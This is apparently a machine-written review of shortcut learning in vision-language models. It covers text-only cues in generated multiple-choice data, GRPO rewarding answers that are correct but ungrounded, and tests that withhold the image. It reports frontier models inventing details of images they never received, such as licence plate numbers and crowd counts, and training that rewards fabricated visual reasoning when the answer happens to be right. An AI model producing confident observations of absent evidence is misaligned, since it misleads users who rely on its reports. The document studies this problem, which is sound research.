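# Shortcut learning from noisy or automatically labelled training data in multimodal reasoning models

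## Shortcuts, automatic labels and how multimodal reasoning models are trained

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder so that it can take both images and text as input and produce text. Developers train such models to read charts, solve geometry problems from diagrams and answer questions about medical scans. Much of the training data now comes from the web or from other models, and nobody checks it item by item. A model trained on such data can learn to answer questions about pictures correctly without using the pictures.

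In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They removed every X-ray first. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, the model scored higher than all the frontier multimodal systems in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference ones. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It probably relied on the wording of the questions and options, and on regularities that the training and test questions share. The experiment shows that a high score on this benchmark does not require the X-rays, but it does not show whether the frontier systems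 used them.

Sometimes a question's wording plainly gives away the answer. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) quotes the benchmark question "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Other giveaways are harder to find by reading. Asadi and colleagues mention patterns in a benchmark's structure and biases that language models introduce when they write the questions.

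### Shortcuts and spurious cues

A shortcut is a learned rule that scores well on the training distribution but does not use the evidence the task is supposed to test, so it fails when conditions change. A spurious cue is a feature of the text or image that correlates with the right answer in the data without being the reason for it. A dataset may contain spurious cues that a given model never learns to use.

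In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether suspected cues really mislead models. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors that a spurious feature might explain. For instance, a model may answer "rainy" for an image of a person holding an umbrella, although sunlight is plainly visible. For each candidate, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the candidate only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the images with the feature, which left 124 cues. In about 37% of these, the most prominent object in the scene misled the model, and in another 33%, the model was misled by objects that usually appear together.

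A model can take a shortcut even while using the image. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows the usual number of some body part or component, and the other shows an altered number, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people stayed above 97% on both. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a generic word such as "animal" made almost no difference. The models evidently recognised the subject from the picture and then gave its usual number, without using the part of the picture that held the answer. Withholding the image, the standard test for giveaways in the text, cannot by itself expose this kind of shortcut.

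Accuracy on ordinary pictures cannot reveal it either, because the usual answer is also the right one. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Seeing What Is Actually There* with altered images, on which GPT-5 dropped from 78.3% to 46.7%. Their prompts reminded the model of the usual fact before asking the question, so the drop would probably be smaller with neutral wording. *CounterCount* gave no such reminder and still found a gap of 42 points.

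### Two earlier accounts

Researchers found this problem in the first large datasets for visual question answering. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, reported that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy, because the question writers could see the image and tended to ask about things in it. To counter this, the team found a second, similar image with a different answer for each question. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, instead rearranged the data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. The winner of the 2016 challenge on the original dataset scored 60.97% under the old split and 34.39% under the new one.

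In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treated findings like these from across the field as one phenomenon. They describe a shortcut as a rule that works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails on examples from elsewhere, whereas the intended rule works on both. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the frame. The network learned to classify by position instead of shape. They also cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. They argued that enlarging a dataset by orders of magnitude does not remove opportunities for shortcuts, because a systematic bias in how the data arise remains in the larger sample.

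### How a vision-language model works

The usual design has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens. A connector, often a small neural network, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and generates its reply token by token. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* describes how developers commonly use very large numbers of image-text pairs to connect an encoder such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions, to an already trained language model.

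The language model has therefore learned a great deal before it receives any pictures. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, distinguish this late fusion from early fusion, in which pre-training mixes text and images. They argue that under either design the model may inherit strong expectations from text, such as that chickens have two legs. In support, they found that counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points when they printed the subject's name on altered pictures, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes. This is slightly at odds with the finding in *CounterCount* that the name in the question hardly matters. Perhaps recognising the subject already triggers most of the expectation, and the printed name adds a little more.

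Developers may also keep some parts fixed during later training. In the main experiments of *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) froze the encoder and the connector and trained only the language model. This kind of training can change how the language model uses the visual tokens, but it doesn't change the tokens produced for a given picture.

### Supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought

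Pre-training supplies general abilities, and post-training then shapes how the model answers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce given example outputs. For reasoning tasks each example usually contains a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and then the answer. Write the tokens of the example as y₁, y₂ and so on. Training lowers the quantity

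loss = − Σ log P(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

by making each next token of the example more probable, given the image, the question and the tokens before it.

The formula includes the image, but the model can lower the loss without using it. Suppose a chain of reasoning begins by observing that the triangle in the figure has a right angle, and the question has already mentioned the hypotenuse. The model can predict that sentence from the question alone, and the loss falls as much as if it had used the diagram. A model may therefore learn to write sentences that read like observations but aren't based on the image. Asadi and colleagues suspect that much of the trouble starts here, because models rewarded for correct next tokens may predict them in the easiest way, which often means relying on prior knowledge. They did not test this hypothesis, but their text-only radiology model does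 show that fine-tuning can produce convincing descriptions of X-rays in a model that has never received one.

Fine-tuning on answers alone, without reasoning, can also make a model perform worse. In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on about 273,000 question-answer pairs, and it did worse than before on three of four reasoning benchmarks. They attributed this to overfitting to the training distribution.

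### Reinforcement learning on the final answer

Reinforcement learning does not need example reasoning chains. The model writes several responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a text-only mathematics project, and became widely known through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

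One step of GRPO runs as follows. The model samples a group of responses to the same image and question; groups of five and eight are typical. Each response earns a reward. Ye and colleagues, for example, give half a point for a correct final answer and half a point for putting the answer between the required tags. The method then converts each reward into an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

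If two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, and the other six are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. A response's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. To keep each update small, a clipping rule limits how much it can gain from changing a response's probability, and there is usually also a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

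Under this formula, if all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the correctness reward provides no training signal. With a success rate of p and a group of G responses, the chance of getting both right and wrong responses is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, this is about 90% when the model succeeds a quarter of the time and about 15% when it succeeds one time in fifty. Rare successes also get more weight, with a single correct response among eight having an advantage of about +2.65. Once every response has the right format, the format reward cancels out and only correctness distinguishes the responses.

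The advantage applies to the whole response, including the reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer. If one of the two correct responses read an angle off the diagram and the other guessed it from the phrasing of the question, both receive +1.73. A response that read the diagram properly but made an arithmetic error receives −0.58. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* that training also reinforces reasoning based on invented visual details when it happens to end in the correct answer. They give an example in which a GRPO-trained model answers a problem incorrectly with its image and correctly without it.

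Blind guessing on a question with four options would yield two correct responses out of eight on average. Lucky guesses do limited harm because they favour different options on different questions, so their effects tend to cancel over many questions. A text-based rule that beats chance does more harm because it repeatedly earns positive advantages in the same direction.

GRPO strengthens whatever most reliably produces correct answers among the responses the model already writes, so whether it favours text over images depends on the task. Ye and colleagues call a task "shortcut-accessible" if a model can earn its reward without visual evidence. Xia and colleagues observed that under plain GRPO their model settled into short, uninformative reasoning that was enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) found that reliance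 on language priors emerged within a narrow window of training steps, consistently across random seeds.

### Kinds of automatic supervision

Both stages use far more labelled material than people can write or check. Developers therefore rely on weak labels, which they obtain cheaply and indirectly without checking each one, and on generated data, which consists of model-written questions, answers, answer options or reasoning steps. The main kinds differ in how they are produced and how they tend to fail.

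| Kind | How it arises | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Web captions | Text that accompanied an image on a web page | The caption omits what is visible or mentions what is not |
| Model-written questions and options | A model writes them from an image, a caption or metadata | The wording or style of the options points to the right one |
| Teacher chains of thought | A stronger model writes reasoning for the student to reproduce | The chain describes details that the image does not contain |
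| Majority-vote answers | A model answers the same question many times and the commonest answer becomes the label | A mistake that recurs in most samples wins the vote |
| Heuristic labels | A program applies a rule, such as a search for a keyword in a report | The rule fails on a whole class of items at once |
| Model judges | A model grades a response, and the grade becomes a label or reward | The grade follows fluent wording instead of correctness |

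Developers often combine these approaches. LLaVA-CoT, which Xia and colleagues discuss, used GPT-4o to write a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning for 100,000 visual questions. In Xia and colleagues' own system, the model being trained writes a caption, and a language model tries to answer the question from that caption alone. The caption earns a reward if the answer is correct.

Automatic labels can be accurate. Ye and colleagues wrote programs that place labelled points on a coordinate plane, draw the picture and compute the answer from the same coordinates, so the label is exact. This method does not work for photographs or X-rays, because a person or a program has to interpret the picture before labelling it.

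### Random errors and errors that follow a cue

The usual summary of label quality is the label noise rate, the share of training items whose answer label is wrong, but two datasets with the same rate can have quite different effects. If the wrong labels are random, nothing in the question or the image predicts them. A model may memorise them individually, but it learns no rule from them that would help on other items. If the wrong labels correlate with a cue, a model that relies on the cue matches the labels more often than one that answers from the evidence. Training then favours the shortcut, and how strongly depends on how common the cue is and how closely the labels follow it.

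*CounterCount* gives good reason to expect the second pattern when a model does the labelling. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, models gave the usual count for the subject. They gave the usual count more often when the alteration had removed a part (64 to 67% of the time) than when it had added one (22 to 36%). Alzahrani and colleagues were testing models, not producing training data. But a developer who had used these models to label pictures of three-legged dogs would have obtained many labels of "four", and a student model trained on them would have learned to recognise the dog instead of counting its legs.

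Taking a majority vote among several models, or among several answers from one model, removes random errors fairly well but does much less against shared ones. Ye and colleagues trained the same model three times on geometry problems with grey canvases in place of the images, then tested all three runs on coordinate plots with the real images. Each run failed on 45 to 51 pairs of plots that the original model had solved, and these were largely the same pairs. On 40 individual plots all three runs were wrong, and on 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer, which a majority vote would have turned into a label. Some agreement was expected because the runs shared a starting model and a set of training questions, and voters from different developers would perhaps agree less. Yet all 16 models in *CounterCount*, which came from several developers, did worse on the altered pictures, and models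 that gave the usual number of legs for a dog instead of the number shown would all make the same error.

A model can also learn a shortcut from a dataset without any wrong labels. "Tennis" was the correct answer to those 41% of sport questions, and the pneumonia classifier could have learned to identify hospitals from correct diagnoses. Correcting labels would have changed nothing in either case, because the problem was how the answers were distributed across the questions and scans. For model-written data, the corresponding check is to compare the text of each question and its options with the answer before considering the image.

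## Generating questions and answers without giving the answer away in the text

Random label errors and spurious cues respond differently to more data, and some simple arithmetic shows why.

### Random errors average out and cues do not

Take questions with K options whose labels are wrong at a rate α, with every wrong option equally likely to receive the label. The right option keeps a share of 1 − α, and each of the other K − 1 options gets α/(K − 1). The right option is still the most common label as long as

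1 − α > α/(K − 1), or equivalently α < (K − 1)/K.

With four options the limit is 75%. At an error rate of 60%, for example, the right option still gets 40% of the labels and each wrong one gets 20%. The standard error of that 40% is about 5 points with 100 similar questions and about half a point with 10,000, so the right option's lead becomes clearer as the dataset grows. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that suitable networks trained on such labels, with no correction for the errors, approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow without bound. The small image classifiers they trained on finite datasets also lost accuracy only slowly until the error rate came near the limit.

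Uneven labelling errors lower the error rate that a network can tolerate. If all the wrong labels for one class name the same other class, the right label is no longer the most common once the error rate reaches 50%, however many classes there are. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that networks tolerated even skewed errors, provided the right label remained the most likely one by a small margin.

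Suppose some feature of the wording matches the label on 90% of the training items, while the model reads the answer from the image correctly 70% of the time. Following the wording then scores 20 points higher in training than using the image, whatever the size of the dataset. The standard error of a rate p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for the 90% cue is 3 points at 100 items and 0.3 points at 10,000. More data of the same kind therefore strengthens the evidence that the cue predicts the label.

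A model could combine the cue with the image, but this may not change its answers. Suppose there are two options, and the cue and the visual reading make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the cue is right with probability

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

When the wording and the image point to different answers, the best policy is to follow the wording. The image therefore affects only the model's confidence, which rises to about 95% when the two agree. If the wording then stops predicting the answer, this model is right half the time, whereas one that had relied on the image would still be right 70% of the time.

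The 70% is not fixed, because training can also improve how well a model reads images. However, theoretical work suggests that networks tend to learn a strong cue faster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that an idealised network initially learns the cue faster than the real evidence when the cue's strength times (2q − 1) exceeds the evidence's strength, where q is the share of items on which the cue agrees with the label. At 90% agreement, the cue needs to be only slightly more than 1.25 times as strong as the evidence. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer network, a simple cue dominates a more complicated true rule when the cue's correlation with the label is as strong as it can be. Neither result gives the size of the effect in a vision-language model.

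### Wrong options written by a model

Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, found a cue of about this strength in multiple-choice questions they had generated themselves. The team, from the self-driving vehicle company Zoox, wanted a model that could tell what another road user is doing. They used 59,940 ten-second clips of traffic seen from above. In each clip, a program used rules to label one road user's movement as, for example, "lane change", "U-turn" or "reversing". In about 19% of the clips, an automated check found that the road user was out of view, and the label became "agent not visible".

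Gemini 2.5 generated the questions and answer options in two stages. First, it turned each label into a question and a correct answer in ordinary language, with instructions to add nothing beyond the label. Then it received the question, the clip and the correct answer, and wrote three wrong options that were meant to sound plausible but not match the clip.

The right answers were spread evenly over the four positions, and a manual check of a random sample found no obvious giveaways such as differences in length or jargon. The team then gave the text without the video to three models that had not been trained on the dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.7% and Qwen2-VL-7B 29.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer might have concluded from these scores that the cues in the text were weak.

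The results were very different after fine-tuning. Kulgod and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on the questions and clips, and it scored 93.8% on held-out questions. They then tested it with the video blanked out. "Agent not visible" is arguably the correct answer for a blank clip, so they scored questions with and without that option separately. On questions without it, the model still scored 91.9%, or 67 points above chance. On questions where "agent not visible" was a wrong option, a model that relied on the video should have chosen it and scored close to zero, but this model scored 64.7%.

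The generator scored only 13 points above chance without training on the data, so testing it this way missed most of the problem. An untrained model has to find the giveaway within a single question, whereas the fine-tuned model could learn from about 58,000 examples how correct answers tend to be worded, much as the text-only radiology model did with chest X-ray questions.

For the human baseline, expert labellers reviewed 360 of the questions and scored 88.7%, about 5 points below the fine-tuned model. Kulgod and colleagues list three possible reasons for the gap: the small sample, cues in the input, and patterns in incorrect labels that the model learned. When a program generates the labels, a score above the experts' is a good reason to examine the answer options before crediting the model.

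### What such cues look like

The driving study did not identify the cue, but one possibility is a difference in style between the right and wrong options. Although one model wrote them all, it closely paraphrased a label for the right answer and invented the wrong ones freely.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) traced the cues to individual words in a text-only task. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral recreate part of a well-known dataset, using the instructions given to the original crowd workers. For each photo caption, the workers had written three sentences: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Without seeing the captions, a classifier correctly identified the type of 72% of the human-written sentences and 86 to 96% of the model-written ones. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by writing that the people were swimming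 in a pool. The word "swimming" appeared more than 16,000 times in the GPT-4 sentences used to train the classifier, and 92% of those appearances were in false sentences.

Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the labels in the human-written data. Checking labels for accuracy would therefore have favoured the GPT-4 dataset, even though it had the stronger cues.

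*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options from several language models resembled one another but generally differed from those written by people. If a dataset pairs human-written answers with model-written wrong options, switching to another model may therefore not help much, because a similar cue could remain.

People also leave cues when they write questions. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited 306 existing medical questions in which the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the rest. Making the options more even while keeping the same answer lowered model accuracy by 6.6 points on average. Developers can at least measure length directly, but the reviewers of the driving questions had looked for differences in length and still missed a cue worth 67 points.

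### Borrowing wrong options from other questions

The Zoox team kept the first stage of generation and replaced the second. For a clip labelled "lane change", a program picks three other manoeuvres, such as "U-turn", "reversing" and "stopped". For each one, it takes the correct answer Gemini wrote for another clip with that label and changes the road user named in it to match the question. All four options were therefore written as correct answers to some clip, so their style no longer distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones.

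Differences in label frequency can still help a model guess the answer. If all L labels were equally common, each would be the right answer in 1/L of the questions and a wrong option in 3/L, so it would be right in a quarter of the questions where it appeared. "Agent not visible" was nearly three times as common as the other labels. If the program drew wrong labels evenly from the 12 alternatives, this option would be right in about 48% of the questions that contained it. This is another reason to score the questions without it separately, as the table does for the blind test.

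| Wrong options | Parts trained | Accuracy with video | Blind accuracy, no "agent not visible" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | Language model only | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| Borrowed | Language model only | 75.7% | 27.9% |
| Borrowed | Language model only, options dropped early | 77.3% | 30.4% |
| Borrowed | Whole model | 88.1% | 29.5% |
| Borrowed | Whole model, options dropped early | 92.1% | 29.9% |

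With borrowed options, blind accuracy fell from 91.9% to 27.9%. On questions with "agent not visible" as a wrong option, it fell from 64.7% to 0.2%, as expected from a model that depends on the clip.

Accuracy with the video also fell, by 18 points, although the clips and the training method were the same. The borrowed options may have been somewhat harder, but much of the earlier score probably came from the text. Views of traffic from above are rare in ordinary pre-training data, and the first runs kept the image encoder and the connector frozen. Training these parts as well raised accuracy by 12 points. The model-written options had largely hidden the need for this training, because the frozen version had already reached 93.8% with them.

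### Dropping the options early in training

The second part of the repair changes the order of training. At first, the program removes the options from many of the questions, and the model has to write out the correct answer. With no options to compare, the model can rely only on the clip and the overall frequency of each answer. The program gradually restores the options as training proceeds.

The published schedule gives the share of questions without options at step t as

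max(d_min, d_max − d_min(t/τ)²),

with d_max at 100%, d_min at 0 and τ at 670 steps. With d_min at zero, the term that should shrink the share disappears, and the options would never come back. The intended formula was probably d_max − (d_max − d_min)(t/τ)². In that case 75% of the questions would lack options at step 335 and none would from step 670 onwards, in runs of up to 2,500 steps.

Kulgod and colleagues credit this curriculum with better visual grounding. When they trained the whole model, the curriculum raised accuracy from 88.1% to 92.1%, and it raised the share of questions answered correctly in all four orderings of the options from 84.4% to 87.6%. But blind accuracy did not fall. It went from 29.5% to 29.9% with the whole model trained, and from 27.9% to 30.4% with the visual parts frozen. With 1,796 test questions, these blind scores have a standard error of at least one point,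 and the settings list a single random seed. The borrowed options seem to have removed the text cue, while the curriculum seems to have helped the model learn the task.

These results come from one task and one small model. Kulgod and colleagues add that Gemini may have had little exposure to clips filmed from above, which could have made its wrong options unusually easy to recognise. The method also suited their task particularly well because every question asked for a manoeuvre from the same short list, so any borrowed answer made sense as an option.

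### Where borrowed options fall short

In *SUREON*, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) generated questions about surgical videos from the surgeons' narration and compared several sources of wrong options. For each source, they measured Qwen3-VL-8B's blind accuracy (its accuracy without seeing the video), first without further training and then after training on only the text of the questions and options. Random guessing would score 25%.

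| Source of the three wrong options | Blind accuracy, untrained | Blind accuracy after text-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model-written options | 57.7% | 81.8% |
| True answers to other questions of the same type | 55.6% | 69.9% |
| Options from three models, written in the style of true answers | 40.1% | 78.9% |

Borrowing wrong options helped the trained model less than it had in the driving study. One likely reason is that surgical questions often narrow down the answer. If the question mentions the operation or its current stage, an answer borrowed from another operation may clearly not fit. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that such wording can give away the answer whatever the wrong options are.

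The methods also rank differently in the two columns. The mixture of three models has the lowest blind accuracy before training, but borrowed answers have the lowest after training. With options from Llama alone, imitating the style of true answers lowered blind accuracy before training from 48.1% to 40.8% but raised it after training from 88.2% to 90.4%. A developer who tuned the generator against an untrained model would therefore have made the training data slightly worse.

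Perez and colleagues therefore also removed the questions that text-only models could answer consistently, which were 62% of those they screened. Training on the remaining 76,000 items instead of all 176,600 raised accuracy with video from 39.5% to 48.2%, and increased the advantage over answering without video from 16.8 to 29.1 points. The test questions had gone through a similar filter, which probably favoured the model trained on filtered data. Text-answerable questions are also common in other datasets. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Watch Before You Answer* that GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of Video-R1-260K, a widely used training set, from the text alone. In one question about where a person was pouring cooking oil, "into the wok" was the only likely answer, because the other options were the sink, the floor and the counter.

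Rewriting the wrong options can also make them too convincing. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied text-only exam questions for Ukrainian judges. Without seeing the question, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% with the published options but only 16.8% with rewritten wrong options, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low means the options still carry information about the answer, because a model could learn to avoid whichever option looks most convincing.

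Wrong options borrowed from other questions may not match the picture, which can reveal the answer even when the text does not. NExT-QA, a video benchmark, takes its wrong options from similar questions. In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the video and the options but not the question. It scored 62.3%, compared with 79.6% with the question and 20% for guessing. The model could often pick the option that best matched the video. The researchers then had a language model write new wrong options from a description of each video, and kept varied ones that resembled the footage. Accuracy without the question fell to 25.6%. Because a model wrote these options, a developer who trains on them would also need to test for cues in the text.

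Generated questions can avoid giving the answer away in their text. *SOMA* (2026), a dataset about human behaviour and movement in first-person video, fills question templates from human annotations. It corrects grammatical errors and cut-off options, since these can reveal the right answer, and uses a language model to check the questions against the annotations. A model trained only on the text of the whole training set scored close to chance on the benchmark, while one trained with video and motion data scored 16.65 points higher.

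### Wrong options as part of the reward

In reinforcement learning, weak wrong options cause trouble even without a stylistic cue, because a model can earn the reward by elimination. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the probability that faulty reasoning still ends at the right option as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option despite its faulty reasoning. Adding more options shrinks only the second term. Obviously wrong options raise s, and with it the number of undeserved rewards.

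One experiment tested how the strength of wrong options affects training, using text-only questions cut down to the right answer and one wrong option. After GRPO training, Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% with the weakest wrong options and 47.0% with the strongest, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% and 53.2%. Choosing the wrong option at random worked almost as well as choosing the strongest, with scores of 46.7% and 52.4%, so very weak options caused most of the drop in scores.

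Some developers avoid the problem by making multiple-choice questions open-ended throughout training, whereas Zoox drops the options only early on. Guo and colleagues prefer to keep the options and have a model write more tempting wrong ones, because a good wrong option exposes a specific misconception and rewriting a question can change its meaning. For visual questions, this risks repeating the problem in the driving data, where the wrong options seemed plausible to reviewers but still gave the answer away to a model trained on them.

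## Testing whether questions can be answered without the image

In the driving study, the team found the text cue only when they blanked out the video for a model they had already fine-tuned. Some versions of this test take fewer resources than others, but each misses some shortcuts.

| Test | What it requires | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the image from an untrained model | One extra evaluation run | Questions the model can already answer from its knowledge or the wording | Cues that a model learns only from many examples |
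| Withhold the image and ask for a guess | A second run with a different prompt | Answers that a cautious model would otherwise refuse to give | Cues that the model uses only when it proceeds as if it had an image |
| Train a text-only model and test it on held-out questions | Minutes to hours on one machine | Learnable patterns in the wording, options and answer frequencies | Cues in the images |
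| Substitute a wrong or altered image | New images with known answers | Answers that stay the same when the evidence changes | Why they stay the same |
| Train a probe on internal activations | The model's weights, and labels for the behaviour | Internal differences that accompany blind answering | Whether those differences cause it |

### Withholding the image

Asadi and colleagues first tested how models respond when an image is missing. They wrote 200 open-ended questions, called Phantom-0, with ten in each of 20 categories such as brain scans, licence plates and crowds, and sent them without images. A response counted as a "mirage" if GPT-5 found no mention of a missing image and no sign of uncertainty in it. All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. For most of them, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when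 the prompt included a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

The details in these responses were invented. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate measures whether a model reports that the image is missing. To find out how often answers given without the image are correct, Asadi and colleagues ran four frontier models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro) on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Their mirage score is accuracy without the image divided by accuracy with it. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

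They also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Some of their own counts do not fit this claim. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images. That is 32%, compared with 68.8% with images, a gain of about 37 points. The counts may come from a different run.

Benchmarks on similar subjects can differ in how much a model's score depends on the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from diagnostic questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from JAMA. They then selected 175 of the New England Journal questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the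 image. GPT-5 still answered 37.7% of these correctly without the images, compared with 20% for guessing.

The wrong options helped GPT-5 answer without the image. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with options from other questions, the model's blind accuracy fell to 20%, while its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%. Either the original wrong options hinted at the right diagnosis or the model had memorised the published questions. Shuffling the original options also lowered blind accuracy, to 32.0%, which suggests that the model relied partly on their memorised order.

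More recent models can score very low on blind tests when the questions are open-ended and carefully written by people. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. It scored 53.6% with the media and 6.6% without. In the blind test, it answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts, but 67 at least once. Many of the correct blind answers were to questions with two possible answers, but the wording of some questions gave the answer away. One question asked what had created the "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, and the model correctly proposed a flood or mudflow. The blind prompt told the model not to guess, so 6.6% probably understates what it could have scored from the text.

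### Correcting for chance

The mirage score counts lucky guesses as if they were knowledge. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without on questions with four options. The raw ratio is 60/80 = 0.75. Guessing alone would give 25%, however, so a fairer comparison subtracts that from both scores:

(blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance) = (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) ≈ 0.64.

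A model that learned nothing from the text would still have a raw ratio of 25/80, or 0.31, but its corrected ratio would be zero. The correction matters most when questions have few answer options. In Asadi and colleagues' version of VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, every question has a yes-or-no answer, so a model with 80% accuracy would have a mirage score of about 0.63 even if it guessed at random whenever the image was withheld.

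Ye and colleagues calculated both ratios for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before any further training:

| Benchmark (multiple-choice questions) | With image | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MathVista | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
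| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

MathVerse and BLINK have similar raw ratios, but most of BLINK's score without the image comes from chance. The chance-corrected ratio is less stable because it divides by a smaller number, and its 95% interval for BLINK runs from 0.09 to 0.45. It also depends on the chance level chosen. On HallusionBench, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, the corrected ratio is 0.79 if chance is set to zero and −0.26 if it is set to 50%.

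Even a corrected ratio describes the benchmark better than it describes the model. Two models could both score 80% with images and 60% without, even if one uses the image only when it can't answer from the text, while the other uses the image whenever it has one and relies on the text otherwise. Only the second would give the right answer when the image contradicts what the text suggests. A high mirage score therefore shows that a model can answer many of the questions without images, but not that it ignores images it receives, which Asadi and colleagues explicitly decline to claim.

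### Asking the model to guess

Some models refuse to answer without an image. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions without the images, far below chance, because it often declined to answer. Such a low score is little evidence of whether the questions require the image. The obvious remedy is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess.

For other models, the instruction to guess makes the test understate how well they can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on three benchmarks when told to guess than when the image was simply left out. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse when guessing in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. They suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, whereas one that proceeds as if it had an image also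 draws on hidden patterns in the dataset. They also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two benchmarks they tried.

The comparison covers one model, and the guessing prompt also asked it to write down its reasons, which may explain some of the drop. Either way, a developer who screens questions only by asking a model to guess may keep some that it could answer without the image. It would be safer to run both versions and remove any question the model answers correctly in either.

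### Removing the questions that models answer blind

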